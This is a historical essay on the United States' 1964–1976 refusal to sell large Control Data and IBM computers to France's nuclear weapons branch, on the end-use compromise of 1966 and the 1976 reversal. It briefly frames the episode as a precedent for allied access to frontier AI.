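# Cold War computer embargoes against allies, and what they suggest about access to frontier AI

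## Why a country would refuse computers to its own allies

Governments use export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have their most advanced technology. During the Cold War the United States aimed most of its controls on computers at the Soviet Union and other communist states, but it sometimes applied them to friendly countries too. In the mid-1960s it refused to let France, a NATO ally, have the largest American computers because they would have helped France build a hydrogen bomb. It later rationed supercomputers worldwide, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. A denial is a government's refusal to let a friendly state buy or use a technology, either entirely or for a stated purpose. The subject is relevant again because many American allies now depend on American companies for AI chips and for frontier models, the most capable AI models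 of their day.

### The machines

In 1964 the fastest computer in the world was the Control Data 6600, designed by Seymour Cray at the Control Data Corporation of Minneapolis. It had 400,000 transistors and more than a hundred miles of wiring, and Freon refrigeration kept it from overheating. According to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign*, it executed 3 million instructions a second and remained the fastest computer until Cray's 7600 in 1969. IBM's Stretch, the previous record holder, was roughly a third as fast. *Control Data 6600*, in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, gives a higher figure of about 10 million, which equals one instruction per clock tick and is better read as a maximum than as a working speed. With its peripherals the computer took up some 750 square feet. Dr. Dobb's puts the price at $7 million to $10 million, depending on options.

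Weapons laboratories were the first to get the most powerful computers. IBM's first Stretch went to Los Alamos in 1961, and *Supercomputers The Amazing Race* (Bell, 2015) dates the supercomputer era from Control Data's delivery of a 6600 to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in 1964. The laboratories had wanted more computing power for years. According to the historian Robert Seidel, the mathematician John von Neumann tried to calculate the final behavior of a mass of metal under compression, but failed because he had only desk calculators, and proposed scale experiments instead.

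*The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* identifies two kinds of calculation that made weapons design so demanding. In mesh computation, the designer divides the device into small cells, and the computer calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell over many small time steps. Smaller cells give more accurate results but require much more work. In two dimensions, halving the width of the cells quadruples their number, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, so the work grows eightfold. Monte Carlo modelling follows many individual particles, such as neutrons, through the material, draws each one's next collision at random, and averages the results. The random error falls only with the square root of the number of particles, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the work.

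Weather services and aircraft makers wanted the same computers as bomb designers, for much the same arithmetic. A forecaster calculates on a mesh covering the atmosphere and needs the result before the weather arrives, while an aerodynamicist uses a mesh around a wing. Control Data sold about a hundred 6600s, many of them outside the usual government and military market. No one could tell from the hardware whether a 6600 would be used to design bombs or forecast the weather.

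How much a weapons programme gains from a fast computer depends on what it already has. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, point out that designers worked on the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating an explosion takes test data and computer codes as well as speed. A country that already has data from its own tests can use a fast computer to reduce the number of further tests. The report concerns much later machines, but its reasoning also applies to the 1960s. It suggests that a refusal most hinders a country that has test data but is still developing its weapons, as France was after testing its first atomic bomb in 1960.

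### How an export licence works

An export licence is the government permission a company needs to ship a controlled product abroad. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the president prohibit or curtail any export, and the president delegated this power to the Department of Commerce. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* stresses how much latitude the act left to officials, with little public participation in the rules and little review by the courts.

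*Possible Effects of the Proposed East-West Trade Relations Act* (Berman and Garson, 1967) describes the US export licensing procedure in the mid-1960s. Exporters could ship harmless goods under a general licence, a standing permission that required no application, but they needed a validated licence for sensitive goods. To sell a large computer to a French laboratory, Control Data therefore had to apply to the Commerce Department's Office of Export Control, enclosing a firm order and a statement from the buyer about what the machine was for. A validated licence covered that product, buyer, country and use, and the buyer could rarely pass the goods on without asking Washington again.

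The office gave no opinions in advance, so a company had to negotiate a binding contract before it knew whether it could deliver. Many firms that traded with communist countries stopped trying. Commerce approved more than 95 percent of applications to export there in 1965, which Berman and Garson attribute to businesses mostly applying only for goods sure to be approved. Counts of refused licences therefore understate how much trade a control prevents.

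Commerce shared hard licensing decisions with State and Defense. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a White House meeting in May 1961 at which officials agreed on a review board of the three departments. The board would only advise the secretary of commerce, Luther Hodges, but Hodges accepted a minute that he would neither grant nor deny a licence unless the interested cabinet members were unanimous. Commerce was then issuing about 12,000 licences a month, so very few can have reached that level. For those that did, any one department could block a decision, and the goods stayed in America while officials disagreed. Delay could therefore have the same effect as refusal. When a French request for uranium had waited several months in 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that much more delay would amount to turning it down. The arrangement lasted, and Nixon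 (1970) re-established the board with the same three departments.

Instead of approving or refusing a sale outright, a government can attach an end-use condition, a promise that the product will not serve a named purpose. Kissinger (1971), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, relayed a decision that Washington would now require such promises, called "special assurances", for advanced computers going to France only when a computer's maximum theoretical bus rate, the speed at which data moves between its parts, exceeded 200 million bits a second. The rule also covered computers assembled in France, so an American company could not escape it by doing the final work in a French factory. The weakness of any such condition is that the seller depends heavily on the buyer's word, because a computer leaves little outward sign of what it has been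 calculating.

### Adversaries, allies and resale

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. It met in Paris, was not based on a treaty and made its decisions unanimously, according to the 1979 study *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

France was a founding member of CoCom and never a target of its embargo. This is easy to miss because the United States used the same offices and licence forms for three quite different purposes.

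An embargo against an adversary aims to hold back a whole country, and American restrictions went well beyond weapons. Metzger's *Federal Regulation and Prohibition of Trade with Iron Curtain Countries* cites the refusal of $100,000 worth of carburettors for Romanian cars and trucks, on the ground that they would add to the communist bloc's capacity to make vehicles. America's allies had no comparable rule against goods of merely economic value, so they sold more freely. Berman and Garson put non-communist countries' exports to communist ones at $7.5 billion in 1965, of which less than $140 million came from the United States.

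Refusing exports to an ally for only one purpose is narrower and more awkward. Under the policy towards France described in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, officials were to take pains to withhold whatever would significantly help an independent French nuclear force, or would make the United States look like a major supplier to it. They were to take "equally great pains" not to withhold anything else. An official who refused too many carburettors for Romania did little harm by the policy's own standards. With computers for France, refusing too much damaged an alliance that the policy was also supposed to protect, and approving too much helped the French nuclear force.

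Control over resale leaves an ally free to buy and use a product but not to pass it on. *Export Controls* (1979), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that the United States was the only CoCom member to require a new licence each time a buyer re-exported its goods. Other members took this as a slight on their own controls, and it also slowed their exports. In the report's sample of requests to sell embargoed items to communist countries, those that needed an American re-export licence took 189 days on average, against 57 for the rest. The gap was much smaller among requests that CoCom approved in 1977, at 37 days against 29, so contested cases account for most of the difference.

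### France in the early 1960s

France belonged to NATO but wanted a nuclear force outside NATO's command. Britain also had nuclear weapons, but at the end of 1962 it agreed to assign its force to the alliance, except when supreme national interests were at stake. President Charles de Gaulle declined a similar American offer. American policy depended on this difference. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294, barred agencies from helping a French strategic force that was independent of NATO.

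France also had few alternatives to American computers. IBM dominated the French market, and no French company made anything comparable to the 6600. American officials could not easily tell civil buyers from military ones, because the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) had both civil branches and a weapons branch. An end-use condition on a CEA computer would work only if the civil staff kept their colleagues in the weapons branch from using it.

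### What a denied country may do

A denied country can respond in ways that differ a good deal in how visible they are and in how long they last.

A country refused computers may acquire *indigenous capability*, meaning the ability to make a working substitute without the denying state's permission. It has this capability when people use its machines for the work in question and the denying state cannot withhold the designs or parts. A prototype does not count, nor does a machine with a local brand name and imported components. The capability is durable only if it outlasts both the denial and the first subsidies, since almost any rich country can keep a computer maker in business while the treasury pays and the foreign rival is shut out. The country's plans before the refusal also matter, because the denial did less to cause a programme already under way than its founders may later have said.

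*Compliance* means that the denied state changes the policy that led to the denial, or helps to enforce the denying state's rules. It should produce an act that can be dated, such as signing a treaty, stopping a programme, or starting to police a rule that the country used to resist. In 1975, American officials wanted to sell France a large computer only if it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty or became more helpful on civil nuclear exports. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought it extremely unlikely that France would sign the treaty in exchange for the computer, and doubted that a single computer gave enough leverage to change its position on nuclear exports. A buyer that keeps an end-use promise also complies, but only in a limited way, because it applies the seller's rule to one machine and continues the policy that led to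 the denial.

*Resentment* is harder to identify, because governments make angry speeches for many reasons. Here it means distrust that affects a country's later decisions. Evidence of it would be that the country knowingly accepts a disadvantage, such as paying more or using a worse product, to have a supplier that cannot be cut off, and that its own papers suggest it did so for fear of another refusal. The resentment may be out of proportion to the technical harm. Rusk thought that refusing France 63 kilograms of uranium-235 would cause it "only minor technical inconvenience", but that the political consequences could be very serious because France would see a broken promise. His forecast does not prove that a refusal would have caused resentment, and he had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for approval.

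These outcomes can occur together. According to GAO, American re-export licensing led at least three allied governments to help with enforcement by refusing to consider applications from their own companies until those companies had Washington's permission. It also drove companies to find or develop substitutes for American parts, a small step towards capability. It is less clear whether the substitution also shows resentment, because the companies wanted to avoid delays, and a firm can replace a slow supplier's parts without distrusting the supplier.

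A denial can also have little effect, because the buyer may find an equivalent elsewhere, as communist countries did in Western Europe and Japan, or may manage without one. GAO quotes a 1976 report for a commission on American foreign policy, which found that the Soviet military seemed able to make up for its lack of large computers with time, labour and other resources, and to get results comparable to those of Western forces. In such cases the denied programme stays roughly on schedule, the government keeps its existing policy, and its later purchases show no new wish to avoid the old supplier.

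## The American refusal of large computers to France, 1964 to 1966

The United States had been refusing French requests for military technology for several years before Control Data had a 6600 to sell. Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013) dates the start of the embargo to 1958–59, when the United States refused to transfer an inertial guidance system, which a missile uses to track its own position. It also reports that in August 1963 President Kennedy made all American assistance conditional on France conforming its nuclear policy to the McMahon Act, the American law on sharing atomic secrets, and accepting integration into NATO.

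### Two tests and an exception

On 20 April 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, signed NSAM 294, which turned this policy into instructions for the agencies that would have to apply it. He sent it to the heads of seven bodies, including the State, Defense and Commerce departments and the American Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Rusk later explained that the directive set no new policy and only gave officials an authoritative text to work from.

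Under the directive's first test, a sale failed if it was reasonably likely to help France build warheads or strategic delivery systems by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". To apply this to a 6600, an official had to compare the French programme with and without the computer. Designers who lacked it could run the same calculation for weeks on a slower machine, use a coarser mesh and accept a less certain answer, or test more devices. These options affected timing, quality and costs respectively, so a computer that let designers avoid any of them could fall under the ban. Much depended on the word "significantly", which the directive did not define.

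Under the other test, officials were to block anything that would identify the United States "as a major supplier or collaborator", even if it made no difference to the bomb. Computers were an awkward case because American companies made nearly all of the largest ones, and a single American machine at the centre of a French weapons laboratory might be enough to make the United States look like a partner.

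Bundy's text covered both private sales and exchanges between governments, whether direct or through third parties, so a company could not avoid it by selling through a foreign affiliate. But the White House did not intend to "restrict unduly full and useful cooperation in non-strategic programs", and a French weather service that wanted a large computer could appeal to this exception with some confidence. It was harder to tell whether the exception applied to the CEA, which had both civil and weapons branches.

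The directive does not mention computers. The White House left decisions about particular products to technical guidance, which State and Defense were to draft with State in the lead. Agencies had to ask for this guidance before making any commitments. Because State would also have to deal with the French reaction to a refusal, it had reason to keep the list of what counted as significant help short.

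### Why uranium was easier to approve than computers

By the autumn of 1964, officials had two French cases to decide under the directive. One was France's request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the other was a pair of computer sales. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, put both to Bundy on 23 November. Rusk sent Bundy his views in the following months. His letter dates from before the spring of 1965, because he described NSAM 294 as issued "last April".

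Rusk wanted the uranium approved and found the case easy. He feared breaking a mutual defence agreement that the two governments had signed in 1959. The United States had already delivered uranium under it and had publicly associated itself with the programme concerned. To refuse now, the administration would have had to make a formal determination, which Rusk thought Paris would probably take as a deliberate hint that France no longer contributed to the common defence.

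Rusk made no recommendation on the computers, which he called a complex matter that he wanted to sort out further. They had "no comparable political aspect, of course", because no agreement between the governments was at stake. The issue was largely whether a refusal would hold back the French weapons programme enough to justify interfering in ordinary trade. Officials also had to judge how far supplying one or both machines would make the United States look like a major supplier.

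Rusk's letter suggests how governments choose what to deny an ally. He weighed the technical effect of each refusal against the political damage it would do. Refusing the uranium would have achieved little and broken a promise, but refusing the computers might achieve a good deal, and he expected it to do little political damage. An official who reasons this way may well refuse an item that nobody has promised, even if another item looks more dangerous. Oddly, this gives commercial goods less protection than military ones, because a military transfer usually rests on a signed agreement, while a computer company has only an application on file at the Commerce Department.

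The uranium case also shows how loosely officials could apply the test of appearance. NSAM 294 required them to avoid public association with the French nuclear effort, but Rusk used an existing association as a reason to keep supplying uranium.

Rusk was probably right about the uranium, but he underestimated the political damage from refusing the computers. Because no agreement covered them, he had inferred that a refusal would cause no comparable trouble. But the French government could object to losing a machine it badly wanted even without a treaty to cite. Within two years the refusal had reached the newspapers, and a cabinet member from each government was negotiating over it.

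### When Washington refused

Historians disagree about when the United States refused to supply the computers. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965. *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006), a study of the early years of France's computing research institute, dates the refusal to deliver a Control Data 6600 to May 1966. Other accounts give only the year 1966. Neither Mounier-Kuhn nor Beltran and Griset cite a document for their date.

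The surviving documents narrow down the date of the refusal but do not settle it. Rusk's letter shows that Washington had not decided by late November 1964. *France's Tests Cost of Nuclear Centre in the Pacific Is High*, an article by the Financial Times's Paris correspondent, reported that the administration had decided to veto sales of large Control Data and IBM computers to the French government. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted the article on 26 July 1966, so the decision had been made by then. May 1965 and May 1966 both fall within this range.

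The two dates may belong to different events. Mounier-Kuhn dates the denial of a licence. Beltran and Griset mention the refusal in passing, for its effect on French opinion and on relations with Washington, and they may be dating the moment when the quarrel became widely known. The subject was certainly topical then. *Nuclear Weapons* (The Press, 28 May 1966) reported on France's access to the NATO nuclear stockpile, which France had while its troops in West Germany served under the alliance. Those troops were to leave NATO assignment in July, and the refusal of a computer the year before could easily have come up again then.

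Another possibility is that there were two refusals. Rusk was considering two sales, and the Financial Times named two manufacturers. Officials could have turned down one machine in 1965 and the other in 1966, or turned down the same machine twice, the second time after a renewed application. But Mounier-Kuhn mentions only one refusal, as do Beltran and Griset.

Alternatively, one of the accounts could have the year wrong. Both give the month as May, which would be a slightly surprising coincidence if they described separate events.

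A formal refusal in 1965, followed by a public quarrel in 1966, fits the evidence slightly better than the alternatives, but this is a guess. The documents support only a wider range, from the end of November 1964 to July 1966. The exact date may matter less than it seems, because even if Washington waited until May 1966 to refuse formally, the CEA had by then gone without its computer for about eighteen months.

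The year matters for any argument about causes. If the refusal came in May 1965, it preceded France's announcement of its withdrawal from NATO's military command by ten months and could help explain it. If it came in May 1966, it followed the announcement by two months and could have been a punishment for the withdrawal. Both dates fall before the French government approved Plan Calcul, its programme for a national computer industry, the earlier by more than a year and the later by two months.

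### The withdrawal from NATO's command

In a letter to Johnson on 7 March 1966, de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated commands and recover full sovereignty over its territory, which he considered impaired by the permanent presence of allied forces. In *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* (De Gaulle and Johnson, 1966), the two presidents argued over the decision without mentioning computers. De Gaulle wrote that France would remain a party to the treaty and would fight beside an ally that suffered unprovoked aggression. In a memorandum to the other members, France added that the threat to Europe had receded, that European economies had recovered, and that the Soviet Union now balanced American nuclear power.

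De Gaulle's silence about computers is only weak evidence that the refusal did not cause France's withdrawal from NATO's military command. In explaining a matter of national sovereignty, he had little reason to mention an unfilled order for a machine, and even less to advertise that his weapons designers needed it. The age of the policy is stronger evidence. The French government reminded its allies that it had been stating its objections for some years and had already taken steps to detach naval forces assigned to NATO, so it had set out on this course before Washington had to decide about a 6600.

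The timing also counts against the opposite claim, that Washington refused the computers because France was leaving. Bundy signed NSAM 294 almost two years before de Gaulle's letter. Rusk wrote in his letter that relations with France had in some respects worsened since the directive, but he saw no reason to apply it more strictly. The withdrawal may have made officials less generous about the case, if it was still pending, but no document published so far shows this.

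The timing of the later compromise also counts against punishment as the main motive. In October 1966, seven months after de Gaulle's letter and three months after French forces left the integrated commands, Washington agreed to let the civil branches of the CEA have large computers. It would hardly have relaxed the embargo so soon if it had been using it to punish France for withdrawing.

The two decisions are better explained by a common source. The French wrote in their memorandum of March 1966 that the very nature of their atomic weapons precluded integration, and NSAM 294 withheld help from France because its nuclear force would not be integrated. De Gaulle's insistence on a national force therefore led him to withdraw from the NATO commands and also made France ineligible for American help with the bomb. Neither result had to cause the other, though each must have soured the mood in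 which officials handled the other. Beltran and Griset are surely right that the refusal worsened relations that the NATO dispute had already damaged.

### The Fowler–Debré letters

Henry Fowler, the American Treasury secretary, and Michel Debré, the French minister of economy and finance, set out the compromise in an exchange of letters. Neither man was responsible for weapons or the alliance, which suggests that both governments found it convenient to treat the dispute as one about trade, much as Rusk had done in 1964.

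The State Department's published series of diplomatic documents does not include the letters, so their content must be reconstructed from what others wrote about them. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the agreement lifted the embargo for the civil side of the CEA but kept it for the DAM, the commission's weapons branch. In 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt described the letters and NSAM 294 as the only guidance officials had on such sales, and called this guidance "very explicit" that advanced computers should not go to France for nuclear weapons design. NSAM 294 does not mention computers, so the explicit language must come from the letters or from technical guidance issued under the directive.

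France therefore almost certainly agreed only to an end-use condition, a promise to keep the computers in civil hands and away from weapons design. Neither account mentions inspections, reports or an expiry date, and there is no sign that France gave up any part of its weapons programme in return.

Fowler cited prevailing American policy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as grounds for keeping the DAM under embargo. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, written that year, described the draft treaty as ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under the sea. It did not ban underground tests. France did not sign the treaty, but the United States did, and Article I.2 restricts the help a party may give others by requiring it to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a nuclear explosion in the prohibited environments, anywhere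 in the world.

Fowler presumably argued that a large computer would help the DAM design devices for France's atmospheric tests. On this reasoning, an American sale to the DAM would encourage those tests, or amount to taking part in them, which the treaty forbade. The facts of 1966 fit this argument fairly well. The Financial Times reported that France had fired the first bomb of its Pacific series at Mururoa on 2 July, expected to explode about six in all that year, and planned its first thermonuclear tests for two years later.

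Lodal and Sonnenfeldt nevertheless saw "little basis" for reading the article as a bar to exporting computers. They quoted the text without explaining their reasons, but some are easy to suggest. The article is about the "carrying out" of an explosion, and a designer may finish the calculations months or years before a test. If such indirect help counted as participation, the article would also bar sales of oscilloscopes, steel and many other goods that American companies sold to French laboratories. A computer can also replace some tests, so its effect on the number of explosions is unclear.

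Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's reading of the article seems more natural than Fowler's, but his has some support. The words "in any way" are broad, and a computer bought expressly to design a bomb for an atmospheric test is more directly connected to that test than a shipment of steel would be. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also had a practical reason to find his reading weak, because they wanted President Ford to approve a computer for the French weapons programme. They still thought that NSAM 294 gave Fowler a strong basis for refusing, so he did not need the treaty.

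Fowler may have cited the treaty because it was a more presentable reason than NSAM 294, a top secret directive that singled out France and that the president could change whenever he liked. The treaty was public and applied to everyone, so Fowler could present the refusal as a legal duty. This is conjecture, and only the letters themselves could confirm it.

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt were less careful with the directive than with the treaty. They wrote that the directive "explicitly prohibited assistance of any type" to the French nuclear weapons programme, but the 1964 text bars only help that would have a significant effect or would make the United States look like a major supplier. The difference may not matter for a computer dedicated to warhead design, which would probably be barred on both grounds. But their wording shows that, eleven years later, the president's own staff saw a rule that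 required judgement in each case as something close to a flat prohibition.

### One commission under two rules

The civil branches of the CEA received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91, one of IBM's largest scientific computers, in 1968. Despite the embargo, France had 148 large computers of all makes in 1969 by Mounier-Kuhn's count, more than any other country in Europe and second only to the United States. Control Data had made 32 of them, including seven from the 6000 series, to which the 6600 belonged. Washington had thus largely honoured the exception in NSAM 294 for non-strategic work, and the embargo now applied to only one customer.

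That customer, however, belonged to the same commission as the buyer of the 6600. The sellers could see where the machine stood and who had signed for it, but not easily whose calculations it performed. Programmers in the 1960s submitted jobs on punched cards or tape, and operators ran them and returned a printout. To use the machine, an engineer from the DAM needed only a colleague on the civil side who was willing to submit the cards.

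If Washington had insisted on seeing the log of every job, it would have found a name, a running time and perhaps a title, none of which proves what a calculation was for. An inspector who read the programs themselves would also have had difficulty telling, because reactor physicists and bomb designers both use Monte Carlo modelling to work out how neutrons move through uranium and plutonium. Only a specialist would have recognised the clearest signs of weapons work, such as the compression of metal by explosives or temperatures that no reactor could survive. France would not have wanted to show an American specialist such a program, and the United States, under its own McMahon Act, would have had to be careful about what the specialist revealed by asking questions.

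Even perfect supervision of the 6600 would not have prevented it from helping the DAM indirectly. When the civil staff moved their heaviest calculations to it, they freed time on the machines they had used before, and the CEA could give that time to the DAM without breaking any promise about the 6600. An end-use condition on one computer does not stop a large organisation from rearranging its work among all its computers.

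American officials understood at least part of the problem. In 1976, when the DAM wanted a CDC 7600, Kissinger warned in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that a refusal might lead the French to combine several less advanced American computers that they already had. He assumed, without accusing France of breaking its word, that American machines already in France could serve the weapons programme if necessary, which is roughly what the 1966 arrangement was supposed to prevent.

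The CEA's interest in its next computer probably did more than any inspection to keep civil and military use separate. The commission would want faster machines every few years, and each would need an American licence, spare parts and maintenance. If Washington had caught the DAM using the civil 6600, the civil branches could have lost their supply as well. The civil managers therefore had a reason to enforce the separation themselves, but only as long as they feared detection or valued their reputation with the Commerce Department.

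Some indirect evidence suggests that the ban on the DAM remained effective. According to *Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger* (Packard 1970), NSAM 294 was still the main policy restriction on helping French ballistic missiles in February 1970. When IBM asked in 1974 whether it should pursue French interest in a computer for the CEA's weapons work, the American government advised against it. The application that Kissinger was discussing, which led to the reversal of 1976, openly named the DAM as the user. If the weapons designers had been free to use the civil branches' computers, they would have had less need to ask for one of their own. They may have had some access and wanted more, since a programme that needs long runs at short notice cannot easily rely on a borrowed machine, and the 7600 was much faster than the 6600.

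## Whether the refusal delayed the French hydrogen bomb, and why it was reversed

The ban on the DAM held fairly well, but it mattered only if it served Washington's aim of not helping the French nuclear force. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968 at its Pacific test site, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. The United States had needed a little over seven years for the same step, Britain about four and a half, the Soviet Union four and China less than three. France was the slowest of the five, but a lack of computers probably explains little of the difference.

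### A shortage of money and ideas

*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) is the fullest account from inside the programme. Pierre Billaud directed Limeil, the DAM's design centre outside Paris, from 1962 to 1966, and he mostly blames his own government for the delay. The defence ministry controlled the budget and wanted fission weapons soon for its bombers, missiles and submarines, so it refused to pay for work on a hydrogen bomb. De Gaulle went along with this. In July 1962, when a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a first experiment, de Gaulle wondered whether it could come sooner but remarked that such things took a lot of time.

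De Gaulle became impatient in 1965, when he realised that China was likely to build a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he told Alain Peyrefitte, the new research minister, that he wanted a test by 1968 at the latest. When he visited Limeil that month, Billaud declined to name a date because he could not yet promise results. In March Billaud was leaving his post.

Limeil already had an IBM Stretch. Billaud counts American computers among his staff's advantages over the American designers of the late 1940s, and he thinks his staff instead lacked an idea of how the device should work. The engineer Michel Carayol supplied the decisive idea in April 1967, but his paper was so short and modest that his superiors did little with it for five months. On 19 September, the French military attaché in London brought a hint from Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research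 in the 1950s. The DAM's managers saw that the hint matched Carayol's design, and two days later they redirected the next summer's tests towards that design.

Billaud thinks the tip saved only a month or two, because the DAM had already decided to test Carayol's design alongside two others. He has almost no doubt that Cook acted with his government's approval, as part of Britain's effort to join the Common Market. If so, Britain was giving France useful knowledge about the hydrogen bomb while its ally, the United States, withheld the computer, and an embargo on machines could not prevent this.

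The dates also make a long delay unlikely. The CEA's civil branches received their 6600 six months after Carayol wrote his paper, so France found its solution without one. The test came two years before the date the minister had mentioned in 1962, when the 6600 was not yet available. China faced much wider American controls but developed its hydrogen bomb in the least time of all, which is hard to explain if the embargo caused long delays.

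De Gaulle and Peyrefitte did not blame the Americans either. After seeing Limeil, de Gaulle asked whether it was possible to hire capable people, and Peyrefitte set about changing the management. If Washington had refused the licence in May 1965, as Mounier-Kuhn writes, Billaud could have offered the president the embargo as an excuse. Billaud describes the visit in some detail but does not mention doing so.

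Billaud is not a neutral witness. He lost his post over the delay, he contributed one of the main ideas, and he wrote partly to correct a version that gave most of the credit to Robert Dautray, a physicist whom Peyrefitte had brought in. These are strong reasons for him to describe the problem as one that needed ideas rather than machines. But the rival version also attributes the success to one man's talent, so accepting it would not make the computers more important.

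### Whether a faster computer would have helped

The best evidence for a delay comes from Billaud himself. In June 1965 the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all the available computing power to design a new program, which he considered the only sure way to the hydrogen bomb. Some of his colleagues also suspected that the existing programs were wrong. Billaud had other weapons to work on and wanted many runs on the Stretch to test his own hypotheses, so he refused and eventually removed the branch head. They would hardly have fought so bitterly if there had been computer time to spare. With a 6600 as well as the Stretch, Limeil might have tried both approaches.

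More computing could also have helped by letting the French test ideas they doubted, since people tend to spend scarce computer time on ideas they already believe in. In January 1967 Billaud wrote a long report that included some possible designs. Luc Dagens, who led the theoretical work, did not find them credible, and nobody calculated how they would perform. Carayol's discovery began when a colleague noticed something odd in the results of a calculation, and with more runs somebody might have noticed it sooner.

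The refusal may have delayed the French hydrogen bomb by a few months, but probably not by years. By December 1965 the quarrel was over and Billaud was gaining new insights from simulations. His colleagues' disbelief then held up his main idea for about a year, and Carayol's paper waited another five months. A faster machine alone would not have fixed either problem. There is no good evidence for a delay of a year or more, although some may yet appear, because French documents on the nuclear programme remain strictly classified, according to William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive in Washington, quoted by Space Daily.

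NSAM 294 also covered help with the quality and cost of French weapons, and the ban may have hurt more there. The 1968 device was an experiment. French missile submarines entered service in 1972 with improved fission weapons and received thermonuclear ones only in 1976. Turning an experiment into a warhead that fits on a missile takes a lot of calculation or many tests, and the DAM did much of this work while the United States was still refusing it the largest computers.

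Bobin, a physicist at Limeil, recalls in *Insaisissable Graal* (2023) that around 1970 the staff usually had to copy figures from printouts onto graph paper and draw the curves by hand, while Livermore could show colour films of its simulations by 1972. He is writing about laser fusion and does not blame the embargo, and better plotting equipment would not have made the calculations faster. Still, Limeil was clearly some way behind the laboratories it compared itself with.

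### How the ban ended

American policy towards the French bomb changed well before the rule on computers did. Tertrais (2011), in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, dates the turning point to 1970, when Nixon decided to help France. In a memorandum from about that winter, summarised by the Wilson Center, Kissinger suggested limited help with advanced computers and ballistic missiles. By the summer of 1975 American and French officials were meeting to discuss missiles, nuclear safety and underground testing, but the ban on advanced computers for French weapons designers was still in place.

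The next case began in 1974, when Kissinger told the French that Washington would give sympathetic consideration to a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. CERN's *Centre informatique* (1972) put the 7600's capacity at about five times the 6600's. The Defense Department also indicated that it saw no problem, so France ordered the machine through a French affiliate of Control Data.

IBM objected strongly when it found out. It had given up a similar sale on the government's advice that same year, and a competitor had then taken the order. A lot of business was at stake, because the CEA had for many years been IBM's largest customer outside the United States, according to *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972* (Amouyal, 1990). IBM's vice-chairman confronted Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state. The company wanted Washington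 to treat all American manufacturers equally, which officials could have done by refusing or approving all of them.

Control Data applied for its licence in July 1975, and officials at State, Commerce and the agency that had taken over the AEC's weapons work balked. In September Lodal and Sonnenfeldt gave Kissinger three options. Ford could lift the embargo on the French weapons programme, but he would have no obvious reason to give for such a large change. He could make a single exception for Control Data, as the State Department preferred, but IBM was certain to hear of it and protest loudly. Or he could approve one large computer and let France choose the manufacturer. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended the third option, but Kissinger rejected it.

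According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975), the French official Conze asked again about the 7600 on 24 November, and also about help with France's new M-4 missile.

Kissinger finally signed a memorandum to Ford in favour of the sale on 15 May 1976, two days before President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing arrived on a state visit. He argued that a refusal would rebuff France on a project it considered very important, might reverse the trend towards closer military cooperation, and might discourage France from keeping its nuclear tests underground. He saw little benefit in refusing, because the French programme was already so advanced that a refusal would not stop it, "though it may slow that process somewhat".

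Kissinger asked for an exception to NSAM 294 and recommended leaving the directive itself unchanged, which kept Washington free to refuse the next computer. He could have argued instead that help on this scale was no longer significant enough to fall under the directive. To satisfy IBM, he proposed that France might buy a comparable machine from another American company, and that officials should judge later applications case by case.

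The 7600 had also become less exceptional. *CDC 7600* (2026), a compilation of research on the machine's customers, reports that the first went to Livermore in 1969 and others went to the universities of Manchester and London in 1971 and 1972. By 1977 Los Alamos alone had four. The Cray-1 overtook the 7600 as the world's fastest computer in 1976, the year Washington reversed its refusal.

On 17 May Ford told Giscard in the Oval Office that he still had a problem with IBM to sort out, "but I have made the decision". The record published by the Office of the Historian contains no reply from Giscard about the computer, and his next remark in it is about Concorde.

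### What Washington wanted in return

Many officials had hoped that France would change its policy in exchange for the computer. One proposal was that France sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt said officials liked this idea because it could soften political objections once the sale became public, as it undoubtedly would. The two dismissed it because the treaty mattered much more to France than one computer. France's signature would also have changed less by then than in 1966, because France was moving its tests underground, which the treaty did not ban. The move underground also weakened Fowler's old argument.

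Stricter French rules on nuclear exports were a more realistic aim, but France had just rebuffed American attempts to stop it from selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* summarises a letter of 16 March 1976 in which the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, told Kissinger that he saw no reason not to sign the agreements that week and called the campaign against French nuclear exports "tendentious".

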